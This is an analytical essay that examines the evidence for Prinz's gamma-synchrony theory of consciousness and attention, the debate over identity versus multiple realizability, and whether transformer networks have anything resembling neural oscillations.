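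The frequency of gamma raises another difficulty for the synchrony account. Supratim Ray and John Maunsell reported in 2010 that gamma in macaque V1 becomes faster as the contrast of a stimulus increases. Most objects have both high-contrast and low-contrast parts, so cells responding to different parts of one object can have different rhythms.

Suppose a lamp lights one side of a chair and leaves the other in shadow. The cells for the bright side oscillate at 44 hertz and those for the dark side at 40. If the rhythms start out aligned, after 125 milliseconds the faster one has completed 5.5 cycles and the slower one 5, so one group is at its peak when the other is at its trough. They line up again after 250 milliseconds, and their phase-locking value over that period is 0. In the gain model, if a receiver is aligned with the bright side, 50 spikes from the dark side have an effect of 90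 at the start and 10 after 125 milliseconds.

This is a problem for communication through coherence and also for gamma vectorwaves, because Prinz says that a shared rhythm ties together the features of one object. One reply is that gamma comes in short bursts. Over 50 milliseconds, or two cycles at 40 hertz, the two groups drift apart by only 72 degrees, and the gain at that phase is still about 1.25. If the groups are aligned at the start of each burst, they may stay close enough in phase for the scheme to work, but something would have to align them each time.

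Bosman and colleagues offer a better reply. They found that gamma at the relevant V1 site peaked at a frequency 4 to 6 hertz higher than gamma in V4, yet the two sites still synchronized. A rhythm is strongest at its peak frequency but covers a range of frequencies, and the two ranges overlapped. So a difference of 4 hertz between average frequencies doesn't rule out synchrony, at least when one area drives another. But Ray and Maunsell compared neighbouring groups of cells in the same area, and found different frequencies at sites less than half a millimetre apart.

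Some images produce hardly any gamma, even though people can see them clearly. In 2015, Dora Hermes and colleagues reported recordings from the surface of people's visual cortex, in which striped patterns produced a strong gamma rhythm but visual noise and many natural images did not. Fries's and Gregoriou's teams both used striped patches in their earlier experiments, which may be why they found gamma so readily.

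Small groups of cells might keep a gamma rhythm that an electrode on the surface of the brain misses, because the electrode averages over a very large number of cells. But the more a theory relies on rhythms too small or too brief to record, the harder it is to test. To test Prinz's account, researchers would need to record spikes from intermediate areas while people or monkeys attend to some images and ignore others, using images that produce little gamma in the field potential. If the spikes were no better synchronized for attended images than for ignored ones, that would be strong evidence against his account of attention.

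### Gamma and awareness

Monkeys in these tasks show where they attend by releasing a bar, which gives little evidence about what they experience. Other experiments keep the stimulus the same, or nearly the same, and compare trials on which subjects see it with trials on which they don't.

An early experiment studied binocular rivalry in cats, showing each eye a different image so that perception switched between the two. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* recounts that gamma synchrony in the cats' visual cortex indicated which image the animal was perceiving. *Rhythms of Consciousness*, a later study of rivalry, proposes that the contents of consciousness at any moment depend on which groups of cells belong to a large network synchronized in the gamma range, and that this network forms and breaks up several times a second, at the pace of a slower rhythm.

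Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007), in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, tried to separate synchrony across the brain from gamma activity in one place. They showed fifteen people a word for 33 milliseconds, with a patterned mask before and after it, and made the word visible or invisible by changing the brightness of the masks. About half a second later, the participants saw a second word and said whether it was the same. They were right 94.5% of the time when the first word was visible and 52.2% of the time, about chance, when it was not. In a separate test with 20 people, invisible words still had an effect, making responses to a following word 15 milliseconds faster when both words were from the same category.

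The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp during the main task and subtracted the response to the masks alone. Between 80 and 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, phase synchrony at 50 to 57 hertz was higher for visible words than for invisible ones, but the strength of gamma did not differ. Visible words produced phase locking between many pairs of electrodes at the back, top and front of the head, compared with only a few pairs for invisible words.

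The result for average synchrony was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044, against the conventional threshold of 0.05). The researchers had also chosen the time and frequency range by searching the same data for differences, which tends to make a result look stronger than it is. Recordings from inside the brain support the same conclusion. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) showed masked and unmasked words to ten patients with electrodes in their brains. The masked words, which the patients did not consciously see, produced gamma activity in several areas but no coherent activity over long distances.

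Neuroscientists often cite such results as evidence that gamma is a signature of consciousness. The results fit global workspace theory better than Prinz's theory, which places the gamma rhythm within the intermediate-level visual areas. If unseen words produce as much gamma there as seen ones, gamma in those areas isn't enough for consciousness.

Prinz could answer in two ways. First, the strength of gamma at an electrode doesn't show whether the cells for a word's different features are firing in step. These experiments don't measure gamma vectorwaves, so an unseen word might produce plenty of gamma without the right coordination. Second, the "thereby" in his formula requires gamma firing to make information available to working memory, and the gamma that unseen words produce may not do this. But he would then have to explain why gamma makes seen words available and not unseen ones, and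 the obvious candidate in these data is synchrony between distant areas. If he accepts that explanation, his theory moves closer to Dehaene's and loses the advantage of not depending on long-distance phase locking.

Other changes also accompany awareness, so it is hard to attribute awareness to synchrony. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) list late amplification of sensory activity and a sudden spread of activity to the frontal and parietal cortex, alongside long-distance synchrony in the gamma and slower beta ranges. Any one of these could be the important change, or they could all result from another. *Dynamic large-scale network synchronization from perception to action* reports that gamma synchronization was stronger for stimuli people detected than for those they missed, for which it fell below its pre-stimulus level. But detected stimuli also led to decisions and responses, so the difference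 may not be due to perception.

In a 2008 experiment on attention and awareness, Wyart and Tallon-Baudry used MEG to record brain activity while participants attended towards or away from faint stimuli, which they saw only about half the time. Stimuli that participants saw produced more mid-frequency gamma activity than those they missed, whether or not they were attending to them. Attention changed gamma activity at higher frequencies, whether or not participants saw the stimulus. If awareness and attention have separate signatures in the gamma range, it's difficult to maintain that consciousness is what happens when attention makes the neurons behind a perception fire in that range.

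Prinz could reply, as he does to the case of G.Y., the man with blindsight, that attending to a place is different from attending to an object. The higher-frequency activity would reflect attention to a side of the screen, and the middle-frequency activity would reflect attention in Prinz's sense, when a representation becomes available to working memory. This reply is consistent, but the monkeys in the experiments by Fries's and Gregoriou's teams were also attending to places. If spatial attention isn't attention in Prinz's sense, the best evidence linking attention to gamma is about a different process. Prinz can say that attending to a place normally leads to attending to the object there, but the monkey experiments would then be only indirect evidence.

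### Gamma that doesn't track experience

Kemmerer, who is otherwise sympathetic to Prinz, raises two objections to gamma vectorwaves. The first is that gamma in intermediate areas doesn't reliably follow what people say they see. He cites a 2012 experiment by Jaan Aru and colleagues, who varied both the quality of an image and whether people had seen it before. Both affected what people reported seeing, but gamma activity in the higher visual areas changed only with image quality. If that activity directly reflected conscious perception, it should have changed with previous experience too.

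There are at least two objections to this conclusion, but neither is decisive. First, previous exposure may help people recognise or guess what is in a poor image without changing how it looks to them, and Prinz thinks that recognition in this sense is unconscious. This objection requires a way to tell a change in what people experience from a change in what they are willing to report. Second, the recordings came from higher-order visual cortex, some of which may lie above the intermediate level.

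Michael Pitts and colleagues (2014) raise the same worry about reports. Kemmerer cites their work against Dehaene, but it applies equally to Prinz. Most studies of awareness ask people to do something with the stimulus. Pitts and colleagues varied awareness and relevance to the task separately while recording brain activity from the scalp. Stimuli that were irrelevant to the task produced no detectable increase in gamma, even when people were aware of them. They concluded that gamma reflects what people do with a stimulus after perceiving it.

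Castelhano, Rebola and colleagues (2013), in *To Perceive or Not Perceive*, used Mooney images, high-contrast pictures in which an object can take a while to emerge. Gamma activity increased when people discovered the object, and with moving images it increased well before they reported it, so it isn't just a sign that someone is about to press a button. But the experiment doesn't separate perception from other steps that may come before the response, such as deciding what was seen or holding it in mind for the task.

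A stimulus that people see but don't need for the task is a useful test of Prinz's theory. Prinz holds that nobody sees anything without attention, so he must say that people attend to the stimulus, and his theory predicts gamma in the intermediate areas. Pitts's recordings showed no such signal. This doesn't refute the prediction, because scalp electrodes may be too insensitive to detect a weak or local rhythm, but it leaves the theory without evidence of gamma in a case where the theory requires it.

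Kemmerer's second objection is that gamma also increases greatly in high-level visual areas, some of which contribute to knowledge of concepts. Prinz says these areas never contribute directly to experience. For example, when someone sees a bicycle, Prinz holds that they consciously experience its shape and colour, but that the concept they use to recognise it as a bicycle is not conscious. If both involve gamma, the rhythm doesn't explain why only one is conscious. The 22% rise in the frontal eye field raises a similar question about areas that control attention.

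Prinz's formula excludes gamma in conceptual areas, however strong, because it mentions only vectorwaves "that realize intermediate-level representations". But then gamma alone does not distinguish conscious from unconscious activity. On Mole's more cautious reading, the intermediate level merely identifies the representations that normally become conscious. That reading looks hard to reconcile with the neural evidence, because the level would have to be part of the explanation.

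Prinz could instead argue that gamma makes information available to later processes wherever it occurs, but that only perceptual information feels like anything when this happens. This view is coherent and would give gamma a useful role in attention, but it would not explain why making a concept available to working memory isn't enough for us to experience it. Kemmerer considers this an open problem for any theory that restricts consciousness to perception.

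The Cogitate Consortium, a collaboration between supporters of different theories and independent laboratories, published a larger test in *Nature* in 2025. Researchers used three methods to record brain activity while 256 participants looked at clearly visible images for different lengths of time. They tested global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure. They did not test Prinz's theory. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized while an image remained visible. The researchers did not find this sustained synchrony, but they did find synchrony between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what people were seeing.

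The missing synchrony is relevant to Prinz because his intermediate-level areas are also at the back of the brain, and a gamma vectorwave should last as long as the experience does. But it is only weak evidence against him, because the prediction was about synchrony between areas, and the cells in a gamma vectorwave could share a rhythm within one area or in short bursts. A study designed to test his theory would look for these kinds of synchrony and would also vary attention.

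### What happens when researchers interfere with the timing

Recordings alone can't show that gamma helps a signal get through, so researchers have to intervene in the brain. Cardin and colleagues used optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, to show how the mouse brain can produce a gamma rhythm. To show that attention uses this rhythm, researchers would also have to measure how well an animal selects one thing over another when the rhythm changes.

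Drebitz, Rausch and Kreiter (2025) came closer to this in *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex*. They trained two macaques to watch one of several shapes as it gradually changed into others, and to release a lever when the original shape came back. Two of the shapes fell within the receptive field of the recorded V4 cells, so they competed for the same cells. In two-thirds of the trials, the researchers gave a single weak electrical pulse to a site in V2 that responded to only one of those two shapes. The pulse sent a brief volley of extra spikes to V4. The researchers timed the pulse randomly, so the volley could arrive at any point in V4's gamma cycle.

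The pulses made the monkeys miss the returning shape more often. The median miss rate rose from 6.7% to 11.0% in one monkey and from 4.3% to 6.9% in the other. In the sessions that the researchers analysed by phase, the monkeys missed 12.5% of the time without a pulse, 15% when the volley arrived at the least disruptive part of the V4 cycle, and 31.9% when it arrived at the most disruptive part.

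Volleys that arrived at the disruptive phase also slowed correct responses by about 45 milliseconds in one monkey and 70 in the other. In V4, the pulse produced extra spikes only during about a quarter of the gamma cycle, close to when the cells were most excitable. The monkeys were slower when the volley produced extra spikes in V4, but not when it arrived at the same phase without producing them. The disturbance in V4 therefore probably caused the change in behaviour.

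This result is hard to reconcile with the view that gamma makes no difference to transmission. If coherence were only a by-product of signals arriving from elsewhere, it should have mattered little when in V4's gamma cycle a volley arrived. But even if the receiving cells' own rhythm affects their response, much of the coherence that electrodes record could still be a by-product.

The effect may be smaller in the visual cortex as a whole, and for images that produce little gamma, because Drebitz and colleagues were selective about the data they used. They left out sessions in which the pulses had not increased the number of misses, which removed one of 17 sessions for one monkey and 14 of 40 for the other. They also required strong gamma at the recording site and, to study behaviour, used only sites in one layer of V4. Some of these choices had good technical reasons, since the phase of a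 weak rhythm is hard to measure and phase differs between layers. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because shuffling the data rarely produced so large a difference between phases.

The effect was about as strong when the stimulated V2 site responded to the ignored shape as when it responded to the attended one. Drebitz and colleagues argue from this that the interference took place in V4, not V2. It also means the experiment shows that a signal's timing affects its chances of having an effect, whichever object it comes from, but not that attention normally makes the attended object's spikes arrive at the right time. To support that second claim, defenders still rely on recordings such as Bosman and colleagues', in which the V1 site responding to the attended object synchronized with V4.

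Drebitz and colleagues also cite experiments on the motor cortex, in which other researchers timed repeated pulses to the slower beta rhythm. The effects on behaviour and on the connections between cells depended on when in the beta cycle the pulses arrived. This supports the idea that timing within a rhythm can matter, but the experiments concerned movement and the beta rhythm rather than attention and gamma.

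A more direct test of Prinz's theory would disturb the gamma rhythm of the cells that represent an attended object without changing firing rates in V4. If the animal could no longer hold the object in working memory, but still could after an equally large disturbance at another frequency, gamma would look like a necessary part of attention. If working memory survived, the rhythm would at most be one of several ways of helping a signal get through. None of these experiments did this. Drebitz and colleagues found that their pulses had no substantial effect on the course of the gamma rhythm. This suited their purpose, but it means they tested the timing of an input, not the loss of the rhythm.

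### Three claims about gamma and attention

There is good evidence that gamma accompanies attention, at least in V4 when monkeys attend to a place. Several laboratories have found this effect with different measures, and it extends to V4's connections with V1 and the frontal eye field. The evidence is weaker in people and inconsistent in V1, and most of it comes from experiments that used striped patches as stimuli. De Brigard and Prinz also count vigilance and involuntary capture by a bright or unusual object as attention, and these experiments provide little evidence about either.

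It is less certain that gamma helps attention, though more likely than not in V4. Drebitz and colleagues showed that when spikes arrive in the gamma cycle affects both how V4 cells respond and what the monkey does. V4 also synchronizes mainly with the relevant input, and together these findings make a reasonable case that attention benefits from the rhythm. The case would be much stronger if changing the alignment between two areas could make an animal select the wrong object. It is also unclear how much of attention's effect depends on gamma, since attention changes firing rates and slower rhythms too.

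The evidence rules out simply equating gamma with attention. Gray, Singer and colleagues found gamma in the visual cortex of cats without any selective attention, unseen words produce gamma in people, and attention can reduce gamma in V1. Prinz's claim is narrower, because it concerns coordinated gamma firing in intermediate-level areas that makes information available to working memory. No experiment has measured all of that at once, so his claim has not been refuted, mostly because it has not been tested. For now, it is safer to treat gamma as one thing that helps attention in some parts of the visual system than as the mechanism of all attention.

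## Is gamma synchrony part of what consciousness is, or only how brains produce it?

Suppose better experiments showed that cells in the intermediate visual areas share a gamma rhythm whenever someone sees something, and at no other time. Researchers could still disagree about whether gamma only accompanies consciousness, is the way human brains produce it, or is part of what consciousness is. Prinz clearly thinks gamma does more than accompany consciousness, because he says that information reaches working memory through gamma. But his book contains support for both of the stronger claims, and only the claim that gamma is part of what consciousness is rules out consciousness in everything that lacks a gamma rhythm.

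### Identity, realization and correlation

Mole explains the difference with two statements about digestion. The first is that digestion is the process that makes the nutritious part of food fit for the body to absorb. This defines digestion, so anything that did the same would be digesting. The second is that digestion happens when and only when enzymes from the pancreas act on food that the stomach has already broken down. This describes how people digest, but an animal without a pancreas might still digest its food with enzymes from somewhere else.

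The statement about what digestion is makes an identity claim, meaning that two descriptions refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. The statement about the pancreas describes a realization, in which lower-level parts and processes carry out something at a higher level. In an example from Weiskopf's *The functional unity of special science kinds*, a winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew both pull corks but by different mechanisms, so one function has two realizations. A correlation is weaker than either relation. A rumbling stomach might regularly accompany digestion without helping to digest anything.

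The "thereby" in Prinz's formula rules out a mere correlation, but the formula could still describe either what consciousness is or how human brains realize it.

*Neural Synchrony and the Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* (2018) presents the choice between these answers as a dilemma. If a pain is identical to a brain state, it is easy to see how pain makes someone cry out, because the brain state does, but only creatures with brains like ours can feel pain. If different physical states can realize pain, other creatures can feel it too, but the physical state seems to cause the cry by itself, without the pain contributing anything.

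Prinz calls his position neurofunctionalism. Closer to Truth quotes him as saying that materialists "need not choose between functional and neurobiological approaches". On page 287 of the book, he calls it foolish to try to decide which of the two is the "true essence" of a conscious state. If both belong to the essence, a conscious state needs both. Cells in a dish that fired in the gamma range would not be conscious, because they would make nothing available to working memory. A system that made the right information available without gamma would not be conscious either. A functionalist agrees about the cells but asks why the second system should need gamma.

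### The argument from quality space

Prinz's reason for including the neural level depends on quality space, an arrangement of experiences according to how similar they are. In the quality space for colour, for instance, orange lies closer to red than blue does. On page 289 he writes that the best candidate for the level at which consciousness is located is one that "maps onto quality space without remainder", so that it leaves no difference in experience unaccounted for. He believes he has found a neural level that does this. The full argument needs four premises:

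1. The arguments for dualism fail, so consciousness is identical to something physical or functional.
2. Identity claims belong at the level that maps onto quality space without remainder.
3. The level of gamma vectorwaves maps onto it in this way.
4. No other level maps onto it equally well.

It would follow that identity claims about consciousness belong at the neural level.

Prinz only partly defends his rejection of dualism. He answers Frank Jackson's knowledge argument, in which someone who knows every physical fact about colour vision still learns something on first seeing red, but he leaves readers to extend that answer to zombies, imaginary beings physically just like us but without experience. This gap matters less here because most functionalists also reject dualism.

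The claim that gamma vectorwaves map completely onto quality space is more doubtful, because no experiment has measured the vectorwaves directly. Even a complete mapping would support including only the cells' patterns of activity in the theory, not the rhythm, because the patterns distinguish red from orange and the rhythm only coordinates them. If the same patterns occur when a viewer ignores a red square, as Prinz's account allows, they will correspond to red even though the viewer doesn't experience it.

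Prinz could answer that without the rhythm there is no experience to map. But this answer relies on gamma's role in making information available to working memory, which is a functional reason for including gamma in the theory. It doesn't show that a different mechanism in the same role would fail to produce experience.

Neural activity also varies in ways that seem to make no difference to experience. The frequency of gamma changes from burst to burst while a plain wall keeps looking the same colour. Prinz can reasonably say that the exact frequency doesn't matter as long as it is within the gamma range, but then he has to explain why the range matters. If 40 and 44 cycles a second produce the same experience, why couldn't 20, or some form of coordination with no rhythm at all? He can't answer this by appealing to quality space unless there is evidence that leaving the gamma range changes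 or abolishes experience.

The weakest premise is that no other level maps equally well. Suppose three populations of cells fire at the following invented rates, in spikes per second.

| Colour | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Orange | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 40 |

The distance between two patterns is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Red is about 14 units from orange and about 49 from blue, which matches their order in quality space. A computer that stored the same nine numbers would preserve every distance without any neurons firing. It could also record which colour belonged with which shape by using a label instead of a shared rhythm. So a computational description as detailed as the neural one would map onto quality space just as well.

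Prinz's own computational description includes only a filter that passes intermediate-level representations to a short-term store, so it doesn't distinguish red from orange. But it is a rough description, and comparing it with a detailed neural one is unfair. Prinz could also say that the stored numbers merely describe a colour experience, as a weather forecast describes rain without being wet. That may be true, but then something other than the mapping distinguishes an experience from a description of one, and the argument contains no account of it.

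Chin reaches a similar conclusion using a case Prinz discussed in 2003, in which surgeons replace someone's neurons with silicon chips while keeping the psychological and computational processes the same. Prinz's test for whether a level matters to consciousness was to change it, hold the others constant, and see whether conscious behaviour changed. The person with the chips behaves exactly as before, so the test can't show whether replacing the neurons removed consciousness.

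Chin adds that looking for the best explanation does not help either. Ordinary people have both the neural structure that Prinz describes and a more abstract structure that they share with the person with the chips. Whichever structure consciousness is, scientists need the abstract one to explain why that person behaves like everyone else and the neural one to explain how human brains implement the abstract one, so neither explanation is simpler. This is a strong objection to the argument from quality space, because all the evidence for the mapping comes from creatures in which the two structures occur together.

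### Could another mechanism do the same job?

Multiple realizability is the possibility that different physical systems can have the same kind of experience. If they can, the experience can't be identical to a state that only one of them has. Hilary Putnam used this argument against the identity theory in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he pointed to the wide variety of animals that seem able to feel pain. The philosopher Figdor uses "multiple realization" for actual cases and "multiple realizability" for possible ones too, such as extraterrestrials.

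According to Mole, Prinz builds on an argument that Nick Zangwill published in 1992 to challenge both kinds of case. He finds remarkably little variation in how actual creatures realize particular mental states. He also argues that judgements about merely possible creatures rest on theories about the mind, so they can beg the question. Someone who finds it obvious that a silicon robot could feel pain probably already believes that neurons are not essential to pain.

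This is a fair reply to anyone who uses the robot to refute Prinz. But it applies equally to someone who finds the robot's pain absurd, so it gives Prinz no positive reason to think neurons are essential. He has to rely on evidence from actual creatures for that.

The best-known support for his view of that evidence comes from Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*. They point out that neuroscientists routinely treat different brains as having the same parts. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann compared the brains of 55 species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Researchers still study macaques to learn about human vision, and they average brain scans from different people. If each brain carried out the same task in its own way, averaging the scans would remove most of the pattern.

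Bechtel and Mundale think philosophers have missed this because they compare minds and brains at different grains, or levels of detail. For example, philosophers call hunger the same state in a person and an octopus, despite large differences in what the two eat and how they look for it, but count the brains as different because of differences no larger than these. The apparent mismatch tends to disappear when the same grain is used for both, because the hunger and the brain activity are both the same at a coarse grain and both different at a fine one. *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), a journal version of their argument, adds that philosophers neglect the purposes for which scientists classify brain states and mental states.

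But nearly all the evidence about shared brain areas comes from mammals, which inherited those areas from common ancestors. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, objects that the relevant evidence is similarities that evolved independently, not inherited ones. The same objection applies to gamma, since the main experiments used mice, cats, monkeys and people. Finding the rhythm in all of them doesn't show that a brain with a different ancestry would need it.

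Weiskopf describes a case of this kind in lateral inhibition, where active cells in the eye suppress their neighbours and so sharpen edges. In a simple version, each cell's response is the light it receives minus one-fifth of the total light its two neighbours receive. The table shows a dim area changing gradually into a bright one, and the value at each end continues beyond the table.

| | Dim | Edge of dim area | Ramp | Ramp | Edge of bright area | Bright |
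|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Response | 6 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 10 | 9.6 |

The response dips just before the ramp and peaks just after it, although the light has no dip or peak. People looking at such a ramp see a dark stripe and a bright stripe, called Mach bands.

Horseshoe crabs and mammals both have lateral inhibition, but it works differently in each. In the crab, branches from the main signalling cells form a tangle that looks almost random, and they suppress neighbouring cells with histamine. A mammal's retina has orderly layers and uses separate inhibitory cells and a different chemical messenger, GABA. Engineers have also built silicon retinas that have electrical responses like those of living ones but use no chemical messengers.

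Lawrence Shapiro argues against counting such cases as multiple realization. If the mechanisms differ in ways that matter to the function, he says, they are different kinds of thing that share only the label "lateral inhibition". Otherwise, there is only one realization. Weiskopf accepts that the mechanisms differ but thinks they share more than a label, because lateral inhibition has many of the same effects wherever it occurs and scientists can study it as one kind of process.

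Weiskopf's reply is persuasive about lateral inhibition, and it casts doubt on the claim that nature shows little variation. It is weaker against Prinz's claim about consciousness, because anything that suppresses neighbouring signals in this way counts as lateral inhibition, whereas Prinz and the functionalists disagree about whether consciousness can be defined by its function. Weiskopf says that horseshoe crabs perceive Mach bands, but Prinz could accept this and still deny that they experience anything, since he allows unconscious perception in people. Weiskopf also warns that retinal inhibition may not fully explain Mach bands, though this doesn't affect his point about the inhibition itself.

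Bechtel and Mundale's rule that mental and neural descriptions should be compared at the same grain is also a problem for Prinz. "Being conscious" is a very general description that covers seeing red, tasting salt and hearing a bell, and "vectorwaves in the gamma range" may be too specific to match it. It is hard to be sure because nobody has a common scale for minds and brains. The blog post *What is “the grain problem”?* notes that vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision clearly run from coarse to fine, but that it is unclear what the matching series would be in the brain.

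Prinz doesn't seem fully committed to the strictest neural view. According to Mole, he leaves open whether working memory in cephalopods, such as octopuses, produces consciousness. If gamma firing and mammalian working memory were both essential to consciousness, he would need evidence that octopuses had something of the same neural kind before treating the question as open. However, he could say that it is open only because nobody knows enough about their brains.

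Synchrony could also be part of what consciousness is without consciousness requiring neurons. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* mentions an old objection to Putnam, that very different systems in the same mental state may share a physical property. *Neural Synchrony and the Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* suggests that synchrony could be such a property. The two bonds in a water molecule form an angle of about 104.5 degrees, and so do the rods in a plastic model of one. The angle is a pattern, not a function, and different materials can share it. Synchrony is likewise a pattern, but in time, and even two pendulum clocks on the same beam can share it.

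On this proposal, an experience partly consists of synchronized electrical oscillations linking perceptual systems with higher cognitive ones. The paper acknowledges that the proposal is probably too simple, and that the experiments show only a correlation between synchrony and consciousness. Global workspace theory can explain the same correlation by treating synchrony as one way of making information widely available. Still, the proposal shows that a claim about what consciousness is can refer to synchrony without referring to neurons. Prinz would have to give up the neural part of his neurofunctionalism to adopt it.

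### Neural essences and contingent links

Mole thinks Prinz's own words undermine the identity claim. On page 290 Prinz speaks of "neural essences", and an essence is what a thing must have to be what it is. But on page 279 he calls the connection between gamma vectorwaves and attended representations at the intermediate level "neither metaphysically nor nomologically necessary", though he thinks it supports counterfactuals.

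A link is metaphysically necessary if it holds in every possible world, meaning every way things could have been. Philosophers usually think identities are like this, so if water is H2O, there could not be water without H2O. A link is nomologically necessary if the laws of nature guarantee it, as they guarantee that no signal travels faster than light, although the laws might have been different. A link that only supports counterfactuals lets us infer what would have happened if things had been slightly different. "Pressing this switch turns on the lamp" supports the claim that the lamp would have come on if someone had pressed the switch a minute ago, even though an electrician could rewire the switch.

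Mole illustrates the difference with a piece of furniture held together by duct tape. Without the tape it would collapse, so the tape explains why it stands. But most furniture stands without tape, so tape is not part of what sturdiness is. He reads Prinz as making a similar claim about gamma. In human brains as they are, information would not reach working memory without gamma, so gamma helps explain consciousness but is not part of its essence. On this reading, Prinz does not need to reject multiple realizability.

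Mole's interpretation is reasonable, but page 279 doesn't establish it. The sentence there is about the link between gamma vectorwaves and attended intermediate-level representations, not directly about consciousness. Prinz could hold that consciousness consists of both together, even though each can occur without the other, just as being a bachelor consists of being a man and being unmarried. Neurofunctionalism seems to be a view of this kind. On such a view, a creature could have attended representations without gamma, but it would not be conscious.

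Mole needs a further claim to get from page 279 to his conclusion: that attended intermediate-level representations are enough for consciousness in every possible world, with or without gamma. Prinz sometimes writes as if they were, such as when he says on page 49 that "consciousness is attention". The other passages divide as follows.

| Page | What Prinz says | Which reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
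| 3 | He has a theory of how consciousness arises in the human brain | Explanation |
| 279 | Gamma's link with attended intermediate-level representations is not necessary | Explanation, if such representations are enough for consciousness |
| 286 | He makes hedged claims about a given gamma vectorwave in every possible world where it occurs | Identity |
| 287 | It is foolish to choose between neural and functional essences | Identity |
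| 289 | Identity claims belong at the level that maps onto quality space, and a neural level does so | Identity |
| 289 | There is an explanatory gap between experience and physical descriptions | Either |
| 290 | There are neural essences | Identity |
| 293 | Consciousness arises when and only when vectorwaves fire in the gamma range and thereby reach working memory | Either, though the chapter's title, "What Is Consciousness?", suggests identity |

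Mole takes the explanatory gap to show that Prinz has left some of the hard metaphysical questions unanswered. But the gap does not count against the identity reading because, as Chin points out, scientists can establish that two things are identical without making clear why one should give rise to the other. Chin also reports that in 2003 Prinz recommended looking for such identities by asking what best explains the evidence. But Prinz's 2005 division of the subject into What, Where and How Problems fits the explanatory reading better, because the How Problem concerns how states come to be conscious.

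The passages suggest that Prinz intended an identity claim in 2012, and Mole probably gives this too little weight. But Mole's reading is the better version of the theory, because the argument from quality space gives no reason to prefer the neural level to an equally detailed computational one. Scientists could test the explanatory claim by disrupting gamma without changing firing rates. Even if people then stopped seeing the stimulus, we still would not know whether a different mechanism could take gamma's place.

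## Do artificial networks really lack oscillations?

Artificial neural networks, in which many simple units pass signals to one another, are an obvious place to look for a mechanism that could take gamma's place. It's tempting to assume that they have no rhythms at all, but some do, and three questions help to sort them:

1. Does anything in the system rise and fall regularly in physical time, so many times a second?
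2. Does the network's own activity produce this rhythm?
3. Does the relative timing of signals decide which ones get through?

The visual cortex has a gamma rhythm, and a loop of excitatory and inhibitory cells produces it, so the answer to the first two questions is yes. Drebitz and colleagues' experiment supports a yes to the third, at least in V4. A system can have a rhythm without meeting the other two conditions. A computer's fan, for example, turns at a steady rate, but the network running on the computer doesn't produce that rhythm, and none of the network's signals depend on it.

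### Transformers

Most large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. It then revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token's list take in information from the others:

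Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The network calculates three lists of numbers for each token, called the query (Q), the key (K) and the value (V). To score one token's query against another's key, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives a high score when the lists are similar. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the lists, because longer lists would otherwise produce larger scores. The softmax function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The network multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

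For example, a network might process the word "it" in a sentence about a wobbly chair. Each list has four numbers, so √d is 2. Three earlier words might get these invented scores.

| Earlier word | Score | Score divided by 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| corner | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| because | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The network therefore favours "chair" over "because" by about 7 to 1. In the simple gain model of gamma, perfect timing favoured one input over another by 9 to 1. The transformer selects about as strongly in this example, but by similarity rather than timing. The weights would be the same if the computer calculated the score for "chair" 5 milliseconds late, or calculated the scores one at a time instead of together.

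Transformers also lack the kind of loop that produces gamma. Earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning that each step took in the network's state from the step before. Vaswani and colleagues left out this recurrence so that the computer could process all the tokens in parallel. A language model does feed each token it generates back in as input, which can create a kind of rhythm. A model that generates 40 tokens a second repeats its calculation 40 times a second, which is in the gamma range. But a processor twice as fast would raise the rate to 80 without changing the text.

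The processor itself has a clock, an electrical signal that may tick billions of times a second and synchronises its circuits. This is a real physical rhythm, and the computer would fail without it. However, a circuit outside the network generates the ticks, and they are the same whether the model's top prediction is "chair" or "because".

### Angles that mark position

Attention on its own doesn't encode word order, so engineers have to add information about each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues did this with sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths, from about 6 tokens to about 63,000. These waves vary with position in the text, not with time, though they look like oscillations on a graph. The network also didn't depend on them much. When Vaswani and colleagues replaced them with position codes that the network learned, the results were almost identical.

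The closest thing to phase in an ordinary transformer is rotary position encoding, which many newer models use. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern transformers, and *Translution* (2025) credits it to a model called RoFormer. The network treats pairs of numbers in each query and key as arrows and turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains that this puts a relative phase difference into the attention score without changing the arrows' length.

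If a query and a key are each a single arrow of length 1 and point the same way before the rotation, their score afterwards is cos((m − n)θ), where m and n are their positions and θ is the angle per position. With θ at 30 degrees, the score is 0.87 for neighbouring tokens, 0 for tokens three places apart and −1 for tokens six places apart. The gain model also used the cosine of a phase difference, so the resemblance is mathematical as well as verbal, and relative phase does affect how much information passes between two tokens.

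But the phase depends only on the token's place in the text. The tenth token gets the same angles whatever the word is and whenever the computer processes it. In the brain, by contrast, attention can supposedly change the phase relation between two groups of cells while the stimulus stays where it is.

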